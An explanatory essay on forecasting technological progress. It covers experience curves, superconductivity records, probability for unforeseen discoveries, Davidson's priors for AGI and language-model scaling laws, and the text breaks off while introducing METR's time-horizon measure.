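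Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to tell which law would be right. A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. The difference between the laws matters for policy because a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it if Wright's law is right, but can just wait if cost depends only on time.

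### How wrong a trend is likely to be

A forecaster also needs to know how far to trust the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it moves by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift and nₜ is the shock. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels dearer this year, the forecaster does not expect the price to return to the old line, but starts a new line from the new price.

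If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m years of changes, the variance of the error τ years ahead is approximately

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from the forecaster's error in estimating the drift, and it also grows with each year of the forecast. More past data shrinks the second term but not the first.

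For solar panels, K is about 0.15. With ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 10) = 0.45, and the standard deviation is about 0.67. Because the scale is logarithmic, this is a factor of e^0.67, or about two. The forecaster can therefore be roughly two-thirds sure that the true cost will lie between half and twice the central forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the larger errors to shocks that tend to come in runs, so one year of unusually fast progress often follows another. Their correction for this raises the standard deviation in the example to about 0.89, or a factor of 2.4 in cost. Beyond about eleven years, costs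 tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though there was less data for those horizons.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels has done well, without their having to predict any of the inventions that made panels cheaper. In 2013 a panel cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, and they expected the price to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, which implies about 27 cents in 2024. By then Chinese factories were selling panels for less than 15 cents per watt, below the central forecast but within the 95 per cent range.

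### The superconducting record

The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure has risen far less regularly. Deng and colleagues show that it rose slowly from 4 kelvins in 1911 to 23 in the early 1970s, then jumped to 93 in 1987 and reached 133 in 1993 and 151 in 2026.

In 1973, 1987 or 1993, a forecaster could have drawn a line from 1911 to the latest record. The table shows what each line would have implied if the forecaster had continued either the average gain in degrees or the average percentage growth.

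| Year of forecast | Record at the time | Forecast for 2026, same degrees each year | Forecast for 2026, same percentage each year | Room temperature (293 K), same degrees each year | Room temperature, same percentage each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 23 K | 39 K | 100 K | 2853 | 2065 |
| 1987 | 93 K | 139 K | 456 K | 2158 | 2015 |
| 1993 | 133 K | 185 K | 534 K | 2095 | 2012 |

The cuprates did not follow the trend, so the forecaster of 1973 would have been much too pessimistic. Either method would have put the record for 1987 between 27 and 34 kelvins, about a third of the true figure. An explanation might not have helped, because the cuprates were also outside BCS theory, which had led many physicists to believe that the limit was not much above 30 kelvins.

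A forecaster in 1993 would have been too optimistic. Extending the percentage growth would have led them to expect a room-temperature superconductor by about 2012, and even the more cautious extrapolation reaches 185 kelvins in 2026.

The best forecast of the 2026 record was made in 1987 by adding the same number of degrees each year, and it misses by only 12 kelvins. But this was luck, because the record first rose far above the forecast line and then stopped rising while the line caught up. For 1993, the line gives 100 kelvins, when the record was 133.

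The discovery of cuprate superconductors explains most of this, because all the records since 1986 have come from them. Without them, the 1973 trend line might have looked sensible for a long time. There was plenty of other research, but many small improvements to niobium compounds could not have replaced a new family of superconductors.

Even the latest point on the graph depends on which results one accepts. The 151-kelvin result comes from a single team, and its zero resistance is in doubt, so a cautious forecaster might still use 133 kelvins and treat the 1993 record as unbroken.

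If we include materials under high pressure, the record temperature for superconductivity shows no thirty-year stall, because hydrogen-rich compounds surpassed the cuprates. Deng and colleagues list 164 kelvins for a cuprate under high pressure in 1994 and up to 260 kelvins for a hydrogen compound in 2019. Song and colleagues have since reported 298 kelvins, with similar results in thirteen runs.

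### Exponentials and S-curves

A forecaster who extends an exponential trend assumes that no ceiling is near. Many quantities instead follow an *S-curve*, growing faster and faster at first and then slowing as they approach a limit. The most common version is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the quantity reaches half the ceiling.

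Long before t₀, the logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential L · e^(r(t − t₀)). The logistic value equals the exponential value multiplied by (1 − y/L), so the two curves differ by 1 per cent when the quantity has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, and by 5 per cent when it has reached 5 per cent. If the measurements fluctuate by 15 per cent a year, a gap that small can't be detected. The early data may fit a ceiling ten times the latest measurement just as well as one a hundred times it.

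The slowdown may be close by the time the gap becomes visible. A quantity that at first doubles every two years takes about 13 years to grow from 1 per cent of its ceiling to half of it, but only about six to grow from 10 per cent to half.

Forecasters can just as easily infer a limit that doesn't exist. Someone who fitted an S-curve to the superconducting temperature record in 2025 would probably have put the limit near 133 kelvins, because the record had not moved for 32 years. If the new result holds up, that estimate was too low.

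A long exponential trend can also be a chain of S-curves, each of which takes over as the last one flattens. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors described its industry this way. It said that simply shrinking the transistor was approaching the limits of its materials. It predicted that new materials would extend progress for another five to ten years, after which the industry might need a different kind of device. Even if the graph looks smooth, a forecaster who extends it is predicting that the technology still missing for the next curve will arrive in time.

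S-curves are more reliable for forecasting the spread of a technology that already works. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* describes a method that learns from how wind and solar power have grown in individual countries. It also reports tests of the method on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones, and compares it with simple exponential and logistic fits. These technologies were chosen because they have largely finished spreading, so the level at which their growth slowed is already known. A forecaster in 1995 could not have known that level for mobile phones.

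### The trends people remember

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so it is a poor guide to how long trends usually last. If 1,000 measures of progress are rising today, and each has a 50 per cent chance of continuing to rise through any five-year period, about four will still be rising after forty years. People may call those four laws, though they were no more likely to last than the rest.

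The 2001 roadmap's list of improvement trends includes processor speed, measured by clock rate, and the number of components per chip. Clock rate had risen for decades, but it stalled in the mid-2000s at around 4 gigahertz because faster chips became too hot. The number of components kept rising. Someone in 2001 could not have told from the graphs alone which trend was about to stop.

The hindcasts deal with part of this problem. Nagy and colleagues used every technology they could find suitable data for, and Farmer and Lafond included ordinary products such as milk and polystyrene. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster working in the past could not have known which technologies to remove. Farmer and Lafond checked that their results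 survived when they dropped half the remaining technologies at random, but this does not show what would have happened if they had kept the 13.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the lists of expected breakthroughs published by MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly as forecasts. It suggests that people might predict important new products better by following components that improve rapidly for decades, such as computer chips. Once the parts are cheap and powerful enough, somebody can usually build the product.

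This advice works only when the parts exist. Nagy and colleagues tested only technologies with at least ten years of cost and production figures, so each one was already on sale. Their results are good evidence that forecasters can usefully estimate the price of solar panels in 2040, but almost no evidence about whether anyone will have made a room-temperature superconductor by then.

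## Giving a probability to a discovery nobody can describe

A forecaster cannot get a probability for the 2040 superconductor from a cost curve, because the product does not exist and has no price to track. The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that there is no such probability, because nobody can list the things that might happen. His objection is more basic than Deutsch's, which is that no good explanation yields such numbers.

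### Kauffman's missing list

Before tossing a coin, we can list every possible result, heads or tails. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, an essay that sets out Kauffman's view, says that every probability depends on such a list, which statisticians call a *sample space*. If we can't write the list in advance, there is no way to compile the statistics, and probability statements seem to lose their meaning.

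One of Kauffman's main examples is the swim bladder. Some early bony fish had lungs, which helped their gills to supply oxygen. The air in the lungs also affected how well the fish floated, and in later species the lungs evolved into swim bladders, which control buoyancy. Biologists can explain this in retrospect, but to foresee it, someone would have had to list every side effect of every organ, and every environment in which one of those side effects might become useful. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Kauffman asks how we would know that we had finished the list. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) add that living things keep altering the niches in which they evolve, so the list would keep changing.

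Kauffman thinks inventions work the same way. Listing all the combinations of existing products would not be enough, because a new product can give an old one a use that nobody had considered. Engineers built the cavity magnetron in 1940 to generate microwaves for radar, and few people that year would have listed cooking among its uses. *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* extends the argument to new kinds of business. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, a 2026 Noema interview, Kauffman still says that without a sample space we have no probabilities and cannot even define "random".

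The statistician Leonard Savage saw a related difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which did most to establish the modern theory of rational choice under uncertainty. His standard example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Because the egg is either good or rotten, these three actions have six possible results, and the cook can work out all of them before choosing.

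Savage called a simplified problem like this a *small world*. His theory follows the proverb "look before you leap" rather than "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", but he thought nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every way the rest of their life might go. In *Rational Decisions* (2009), the economist Ken Binmore argues that people in a small world can imagine every piece of evidence they might receive and adjust their initial probabilities until they would be content with all the consequences. In a large world they can't do this, so consistency alone gives them no reason to trust the probabilities they start with. Binmore counts scientific discovery among the large worlds.

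The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws a similar worry from the history of science. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which is safe only if they have thought of all the serious ones. *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that they often haven't. When Charles Darwin proposed that particles from all over the body carry inherited traits to the offspring, he did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material. Stanford calls such missed theories *unconceived alternatives*. If he is right, ruling out two of the three schools on cuprates would not show that the third was correct.

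Stanford's argument also gives forecasters some help, because he infers from past surprises that more are likely. Anyone who accepts his conclusion has a reason to give some weight to ideas that nobody has had yet.

### A list with two items

Despite Kauffman's objection, a forecaster can give a probability that someone will demonstrate a room-temperature superconductor by the end of 2040. Either someone will or nobody will, and these two possibilities cover every case, including the discovery of a material that no chemist has imagined. The forecaster would need Kauffman's longer list only to give each possible material its own probability.

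Life insurers already work this way, selling policies that cover death from almost any cause without listing the causes. A policy sold in 2018 could pay out for a death from Covid-19, which was then unknown.

But a complete list of outcomes does not determine the probability of each one. Dividing the probability equally between "found" and "not found" gives a 50 per cent chance of a discovery. The list "a cuprate", "a hydrogen compound", "another material" and "nothing" is just as complete, but equal shares would then give a 75 per cent chance. We give heads and tails equal probabilities because coins are nearly symmetrical and have a long record of landing on each side about equally often, not because there are two possible outcomes.

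Kauffman is wrong that a forecaster must list every possible invention before using probability, but he is right that the usual source of the numbers, a record of past cases, is missing. Insurers can count millions of deaths, but nobody has a comparable record for room-temperature superconductors.

### The catch-all

A forecaster who wants more detail than "found" and "not found" can list the known routes to the discovery and add a *catch-all*, the hypothesis "something nobody has thought of". The philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate of this approach, in 1970. The catch-all makes the list complete but causes trouble when new evidence arrives.

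Suppose a physicist gives each of the three schools on cuprates a 25 per cent chance of being right and gives the remaining 25 per cent to the catch-all. An experiment then produces a result that had an 80 per cent chance if superexchange binds the electrons, and a 40 per cent chance under either of the other two theories. Using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the physicist multiplies each theory's starting probability by the chance of the result if that theory is true, then rescales the answers so that they add up to one.

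To do this, the physicist needs to know how likely the result was if the true explanation is one nobody has thought of. If that likelihood is 10 per cent, the probability of superexchange rises to 47 per cent, but if it is 80 per cent, the probability rises only to 33 per cent. The physicist cannot calculate which figure is right, because there is no theory to calculate from. The physicist can still say that superexchange is now twice as probable as either named rival, because that comparison does not involve the catch-all.

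Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt whether the catch-all is a clear idea. "None of the above" means everything except the listed possibilities, so understanding it seems to require some grasp of everything. They concede that this objection may go too far, because people believe many things they couldn't state precisely. They conclude that people may use a catch-all but that rationality does not require one.

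The worry is weaker for materials than for theories. Chemists agree on what a compound is and could recognise a new one, so "a compound that isn't on my list" is clear enough. It is harder to say what "a theory that isn't on my list" includes if the theory may use concepts nobody has formed yet.

The forecaster must also decide how much probability to give the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base it on how often a person has overlooked possibilities before. The record in superconductivity is suggestive. Physicists did not expect it in cuprates in 1986, in magnesium diboride at 39 kelvins in 2001, or at high temperatures in iron compounds in 2008. They did expect it in hydrogen-rich compounds. If a room-temperature superconductor appears by 2040, there is a fair chance it will come from a family of materials that nobody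 now considers a candidate. This record is evidence only about where a discovery would come from, not about whether there will be one.

### When somebody thinks of a new possibility

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when a person recognises a new possibility. They called it *reverse Bayesianism*. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that the person already had in mind, the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same:

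P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P is the probability before the person thinks of the new possibility and P⁺ is the probability afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 6 per cent chance to a room-temperature cuprate by 2040, 4 per cent to a hydrogen compound and 90 per cent to no discovery. She then reads about cages of boron and carbon, which she had never considered, and gives them 5 per cent. If she reduces her old probabilities in proportion to make room, cuprates fall to 5.7 per cent and hydrogen compounds to 3.8, which keeps the ratio between them at three to two. Reducing them in proportion doesn't determine whether the cages should get 5 per cent rather than 1 or 20, so it can't supply the probability of a discovery.

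Her total chance of a discovery has also risen, from 10 to 14.5 per cent. It will rise again whenever she hears of another route, even if she has learned only that somebody had an idea. She could have prevented this by starting with a catch-all, another 5 per cent for "some other material". She could then have moved part of that 5 per cent to the cages and left her total at 15 per cent. She would raise the total only if the cages looked more promising than the kind of material she already expected.

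Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. The person now has reason to think an affair less likely relative to the two being merely warm friends, so the ratio between two old possibilities should change.

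Their scientific example is Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light would depend on the observer's motion, but they had not thought of the theory. Once Einstein proposed it, physicists changed their relative confidence in the two answers.

Merely dividing up old possibilities can have the same effect. Suppose you don't know whether a cinema will show a French or a German film, or whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. You then realise the language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner has simple tastes and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller seems more likely than before.

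Defenders of the rule could say that in these cases the person first recognises the possibility, leaving the ratios alone, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial because no separate evidence arrives at the second stage. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. He thinks we first have to describe how the person's set of possibilities has changed, and only then ask which probabilities to carry over.

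The rule still holds in the special case where the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare, as may be true of boron cages, cuprates and hydrogen compounds. It would fail if somebody proposed a new theory of pairing that made high temperatures much more likely in cuprates than in hydrogen compounds.

### Moths, Shakespeare and undiscovered oil

In some circumstances, data can show how large the catch-all should be. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a method while they were breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once,

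chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 moths, and 12 species have turned up only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* is that the next moth has about a 12 in 100 chance of belonging to a species the naturalist has not yet caught.

We can see why by shuffling the 100 moths and looking at the last one. The chance that its species is missing from the other 99 is 12 in 100, because only 12 of the moths belong to a species that turned up once. The next moth is in almost the same position, with 100 moths before it instead of 99.

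The naturalist doesn't need a list of the missing species or even their number, so this is a direct counterexample to the claim that probability always requires a list of outcomes in advance. Steele and Stefánsson's description of related work by the statistician Sandy Zabell shows that this is possible because the probabilities are assigned to hypotheses abstract enough to cover whatever turns up.

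Ronald Thisted and Bradley Efron tried the method on Shakespeare in 1987. His known works contain 884,647 words, counting repetitions, and 14,376 different words appear in them only once, so the estimated chance that another word of his would be new is about 1.6 per cent. They tested this on a rediscovered poem of 429 words that the scholar Gary Taylor had attributed to Shakespeare in 1985. The estimate implies about seven new words in a text of that length, without anyone having to guess what they would be, and the poem has nine. The test is imperfect because many scholars doubt that Shakespeare wrote the poem.

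Rescher contrasts undiscovered knowledge with undiscovered gold and oil, which geologists can estimate because they know the extent of the earth. The Good–Turing estimate shows that knowing the extent of the whole isn't always necessary. It isn't always enough either, because the size of the earth helps us estimate the remaining oil only if we also know how the unexplored rock compares with the explored rock.

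The Good–Turing estimate relies on a similar assumption, that each observation is a random draw from the same unchanging mixture. If the naturalist moves the trap from a garden to a rainforest, the figure of 0.12 no longer applies. Chemists routinely break this assumption, because they test relatives of compounds that have already worked and use new equipment to make substances that nobody could make before. After years of work on cuprates, a chemist might find that very few kinds of superconductor had turned up only once and conclude that new families were rare, just as another laboratory began to test hydrogen under high pressure.

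The estimate also gives the chance of finding anything new, however unimportant. The next new moth will probably be an obscure species, and most new superconductors work only at very low temperatures. Rescher is therefore right that nobody can estimate undiscovered knowledge the way geologists estimate oil. This is more because researchers don't sample knowledge at random than because it has no known boundary.

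### Counting the failed years

A forecaster who has seen no successes can still count the failures. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before any observations, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that it rises tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

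The same reasoning applies to a run of failures. After T years without a discovery, the chance of another year without one is (T + 1)/(T + 2). For the year after that it is (T + 2)/(T + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions together for n years, nearly everything cancels, leaving (T + 1)/(T + n + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next n years is therefore

n / (T + n + 1)

If 2026 ends without a room-temperature superconductor, fourteen years will remain until the end of 2040. Counting from 1986, when physicists found the cuprates, there will have been 40 failed years, and the chance of a discovery by the end of 2040 is 14/55, or about 25 per cent. Counting from 1911, when Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity, there will have been 115 failed years, and the chance is 14/130, or about 11 per cent.

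The two forecasters agree about every experiment since 1911 and differ only over whether failures before 1986 are relevant to the chances now. Arguably they aren't, because few early physicists were trying to reach room temperature and none had cuprates to work with. But if every advance restarts the count, failure never becomes evidence. Someone who thinks the 151-kelvin result opened a new era could start from zero at the end of 2026, and the rule would then give a 93 per cent chance of success by 2040.

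That absurd figure shows a fault in the rule itself. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that Laplace's starting assumption gives any project a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in its first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never have such good odds. The early answers also depend on the unit of time. Counting months instead of years raises the chance of success within the first ten years to 99 per cent. The choice of unit matters less as failures accumulate. For the superconductor counted from 1986, using months instead of years changes the answer only from about 25 per cent to 26.

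Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/N, the simplest version of his formula is

n / (N + T + n − 1)

which is the same as Laplace's rule when N is 2. The table applies it to the superconductor.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance by 2040, counting from 1986 | Chance by 2040, counting from 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 25% | 11% |
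| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.3% | 1.2% |

If the first-year chance is low, the start date hardly matters, because a forecaster who never expected quick success learns little from forty years without it. But the answer then depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which forecasters can't determine by counting failures.

### Davidson's estimate for AGI

Davidson developed his method to estimate when AGI might arrive, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since learned only how much effort was going into the research and whether it had produced AGI yet.

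The method has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. If an attempt is a year of research, Davidson's central figure is 1/300.
- The number of *virtual successes* controls how quickly failures lower that chance. Starting from 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/150 with one virtual success, which is the number Davidson mostly uses. They reduce it to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten.
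- The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count. Davidson mainly uses 1956, but he gives some weight to 2000, by which time computing power comparable to a human brain's was becoming affordable.
- The *trial definition* settles what counts as one attempt. It can be a year, a fixed percentage increase in the total work that researchers have done, or a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems.

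Davidson bases the first-trial probability on several reference classes, sets of past cases that AGI might resemble. One is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, but lowers the resulting estimate because the list leaves out failures. Another is well-known mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He considers this class the least relevant to AGI, though it has the best data. He also looks at how rarely a technology has transformed work and society, and checks that his method would not predict an implausible number of such technologies if applied to every field at once. He describes all these arguments as fairly weak.

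If each year counts as a trial, the central estimate is a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate rises to 8 per cent if trials are measured by researchers' work, and to 15 per cent if they are measured by computing power. These two are higher because Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly, which would mean more trials before 2036. He starts by giving the three versions equal weight, adds a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and adjusts the weights for the failure to build it by 2020. The result is about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. With other inputs he finds plausible, the 2036 figure ranges from 1 to 18 per cent.

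This range mostly reflects the first-trial probabilities that Davidson was willing to consider, so it is less informative than it looks. His more robust finding is that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 failed years lower the annual chance only to 1/364. Anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5 per cent chance by 2036 would need to have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

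Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in an illustrated guide that the method treats research as a lottery in which each attempt has the same chance of success. Some critics object to this assumption. An inventor in 1700, for example, had no chance of making an electric light bulb, because nobody had a steady source of current, but by 1878 several inventors were close. Davidson replies with a model in which researchers have to complete a series of steps. It predicts much lower chances of success in the early years, but after about fifty years the two models' estimates for the next attempt differ by no more than a factor of about two. The estimates are close because the step-by-step model does not include how many steps remain. This defends Davidson's arithmetic, but the critics think the number of remaining steps is the information that is missing.

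*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), a response to a draft, also criticises the presentation. It opens by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers whose readers have to dig for them. Davidson's published summary lists his main inputs, and he offers an online tool for changing them, but readers still have to judge many small choices to know whether 8 per cent is reasonable.

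One of those choices is already out of date. Davidson's central estimate assumed that spending on computing for a single AI system would be at most about $1 billion in 2036. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that companies were already training models that cost about that much.

The method also takes no account of the progress this money paid for. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent. In the intervening years AI systems learned to write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems, but the method counts only another five years without AGI. By July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, who could use this evidence, expected a system to pass the harder of the site's two sets of tests in 2032. Those tests demand less than Davidson's definition of AGI, but that probably explains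 only part of the difference between the forecasts.

Davidson had listed excluding such evidence as a weakness, and he presented his figure as a starting point for people to adjust. It remains unclear how good a starting point it is. He suggested testing the method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, but he left that test to future research.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

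Even without Laplace's generous starting assumption, the estimates for the superconductor run from about 1 to 9 per cent. Some statisticians and philosophers would keep the whole range rather than choose one number from it. Their approach, called *imprecise probability*, represents a person's opinion by a set of probabilities. A single number cannot distinguish a coin we have tossed ten thousand times from one we know nothing about, since symmetry suggests 50 per cent for both. With ranges, the first coin might get 49 to 51 per cent and the second 10 to 90.

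One can read the two ends of a probability range as betting prices. For example, a ticket might pay £100 if someone demonstrates a room-temperature superconductor by the end of 2040. A person whose range is 1 to 9 per cent would buy the ticket for less than £1 and sell it for more than £9, but need not trade at any price in between.

The statistician Peter Walley used this approach in 1996 on a problem very like Kauffman's, in which we draw marbles from a bag without knowing which colours it contains. Suppose the first ten marbles are blue. Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance that the next will be red if we list blue and red as the possible colours, but 1/13 if we add green. Walley wanted an answer that did not depend on the list. In one version of his model, the chance of red is between 0 and 1/11 however many colours we list.

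For the superconductor, with 40 failed years since 1986, the same version gives a range from 0 to 14/54, or about 26 per cent. The top is close to Laplace's answer. The bottom is zero because a record of failure, however short, cannot show that success is possible. To raise the bottom, the forecaster needs other evidence, such as the theoretical work that puts the limit on critical temperatures far above room temperature, or the results at high pressure.

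Ranges make decisions harder, because people who accept the same range can still disagree about what to do. Suppose a cable company can spend £1 million now on preparations that will be worth £30 million if the superconductor arrives by 2040 and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of that arrival is 9 per cent, the company expects to gain £1.7 million, and if it is 1 per cent, the company expects to lose £0.7 million. A manager who judges each option by its worst expected result will not spend the money. A manager who wants to limit how much the company could regret its choice will spend it, because missing an expected gain of £1.7 million is worse than suffering an expected loss of £0.7 million.

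A range is also harder to score. The Brier score requires a single probability, so it cannot be calculated for a forecaster who offers only "1 to 9 per cent". A long record would still allow a rough check. If a forecaster gave that range to a hundred unrelated discoveries and thirty of them happened, the range was too low.

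## Extrapolating AI capabilities that nobody can explain

Davidson's method counts the years that have passed without AGI but leaves out what AI systems learned to do in those years. A forecaster can instead measure the systems' abilities and extend the trend. Researchers have carefully measured these abilities, but have no accepted theory of why a system gains one ability before another or where the gains will stop.

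Most of these systems are *large language models*. Engineers train such a model to guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text by adjusting its billions of *parameters* (internal numbers) so that the guesses improve. They know every step of this procedure and can inspect every parameter, but they can't explain why learning to guess text enables a model to find faults in software.

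### Predicting the average error

Engineers measure the guesses by the *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the model's *perplexity*. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow and train on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the curve its best-known form in 2022:

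L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and the text were, because writing is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the five constants by fitting the formula to completed training runs. Despite its name, a *neural scaling law* like this is closer to what Popper called a trend, because nobody knows the conditions that sustain it.

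Hoffmann's constants give a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163) for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Making both the model and its training data ten times larger would take roughly a hundred times as much computing and lower the loss only to 1.81.

Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to use extra computing power. Kaplan's results implied that ten times as much should go towards a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann's implied increasing both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team tested their result by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and far more text. Chinchilla did better on most tests. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of small models and his way of counting parameters.

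In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues also revised the constants, by recovering the data from one of Hoffmann's graphs and fitting the formula again. They put α at 0.35 instead of 0.34, β at 0.37 instead of 0.28, and E at 1.82 instead of 1.69. Hoffmann's constants imply that more computing could lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla by up to about 0.25. The new ones, fitted to the same training runs, imply about 0.16.

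Even so, the loss is one of the most predictable quantities in AI. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

### From the average error to particular abilities

A forecaster who knows next year's loss still doesn't know what next year's models will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called *emergent* abilities, which larger models had and smaller ones lacked, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but larger versions scored much higher.

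Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If its errors are independent, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
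| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its improvement looked much less sudden. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

This is good evidence that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. It is less reassuring for forecasters, because partly correct answers are often useless in practice. An accountant can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten. To predict when a model will be useful, a forecaster has to find a measure that improves smoothly beforehand and know how to convert it into the score that matters.

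The conversion can be difficult even for multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and another group showed in 2024 that a model's score depends on the probability it assigns to each of the listed wrong answers as well as the right one, and the loss contains little information about those wrong answers. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published results and found that task performance followed a simple scaling trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

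The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It calls scaling laws highly predictive of abilities over a limited range, while citing work on cases where simple laws break down. It also recommends "benchmark stitching", which puts models that took different but overlapping tests on a common scale. This makes it easier to extrapolate a general score, but a higher score could come with many different sets of abilities. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 who could have extrapolated speech recognition scores by two years, but could not have foreseen from them that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

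When OpenAI published the losses of its models in 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He exaggerated slightly, since OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing. But those smaller models could already solve some of the problems. On another test, of judging whether a past bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

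### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, tries to measure ability more directly. It gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, and compares their success with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. METR finds it by fitting a curve of the form

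P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon and k determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. A horizon of twelve hours doesn't mean that the model works for twelve hours. It may finish in minutes.

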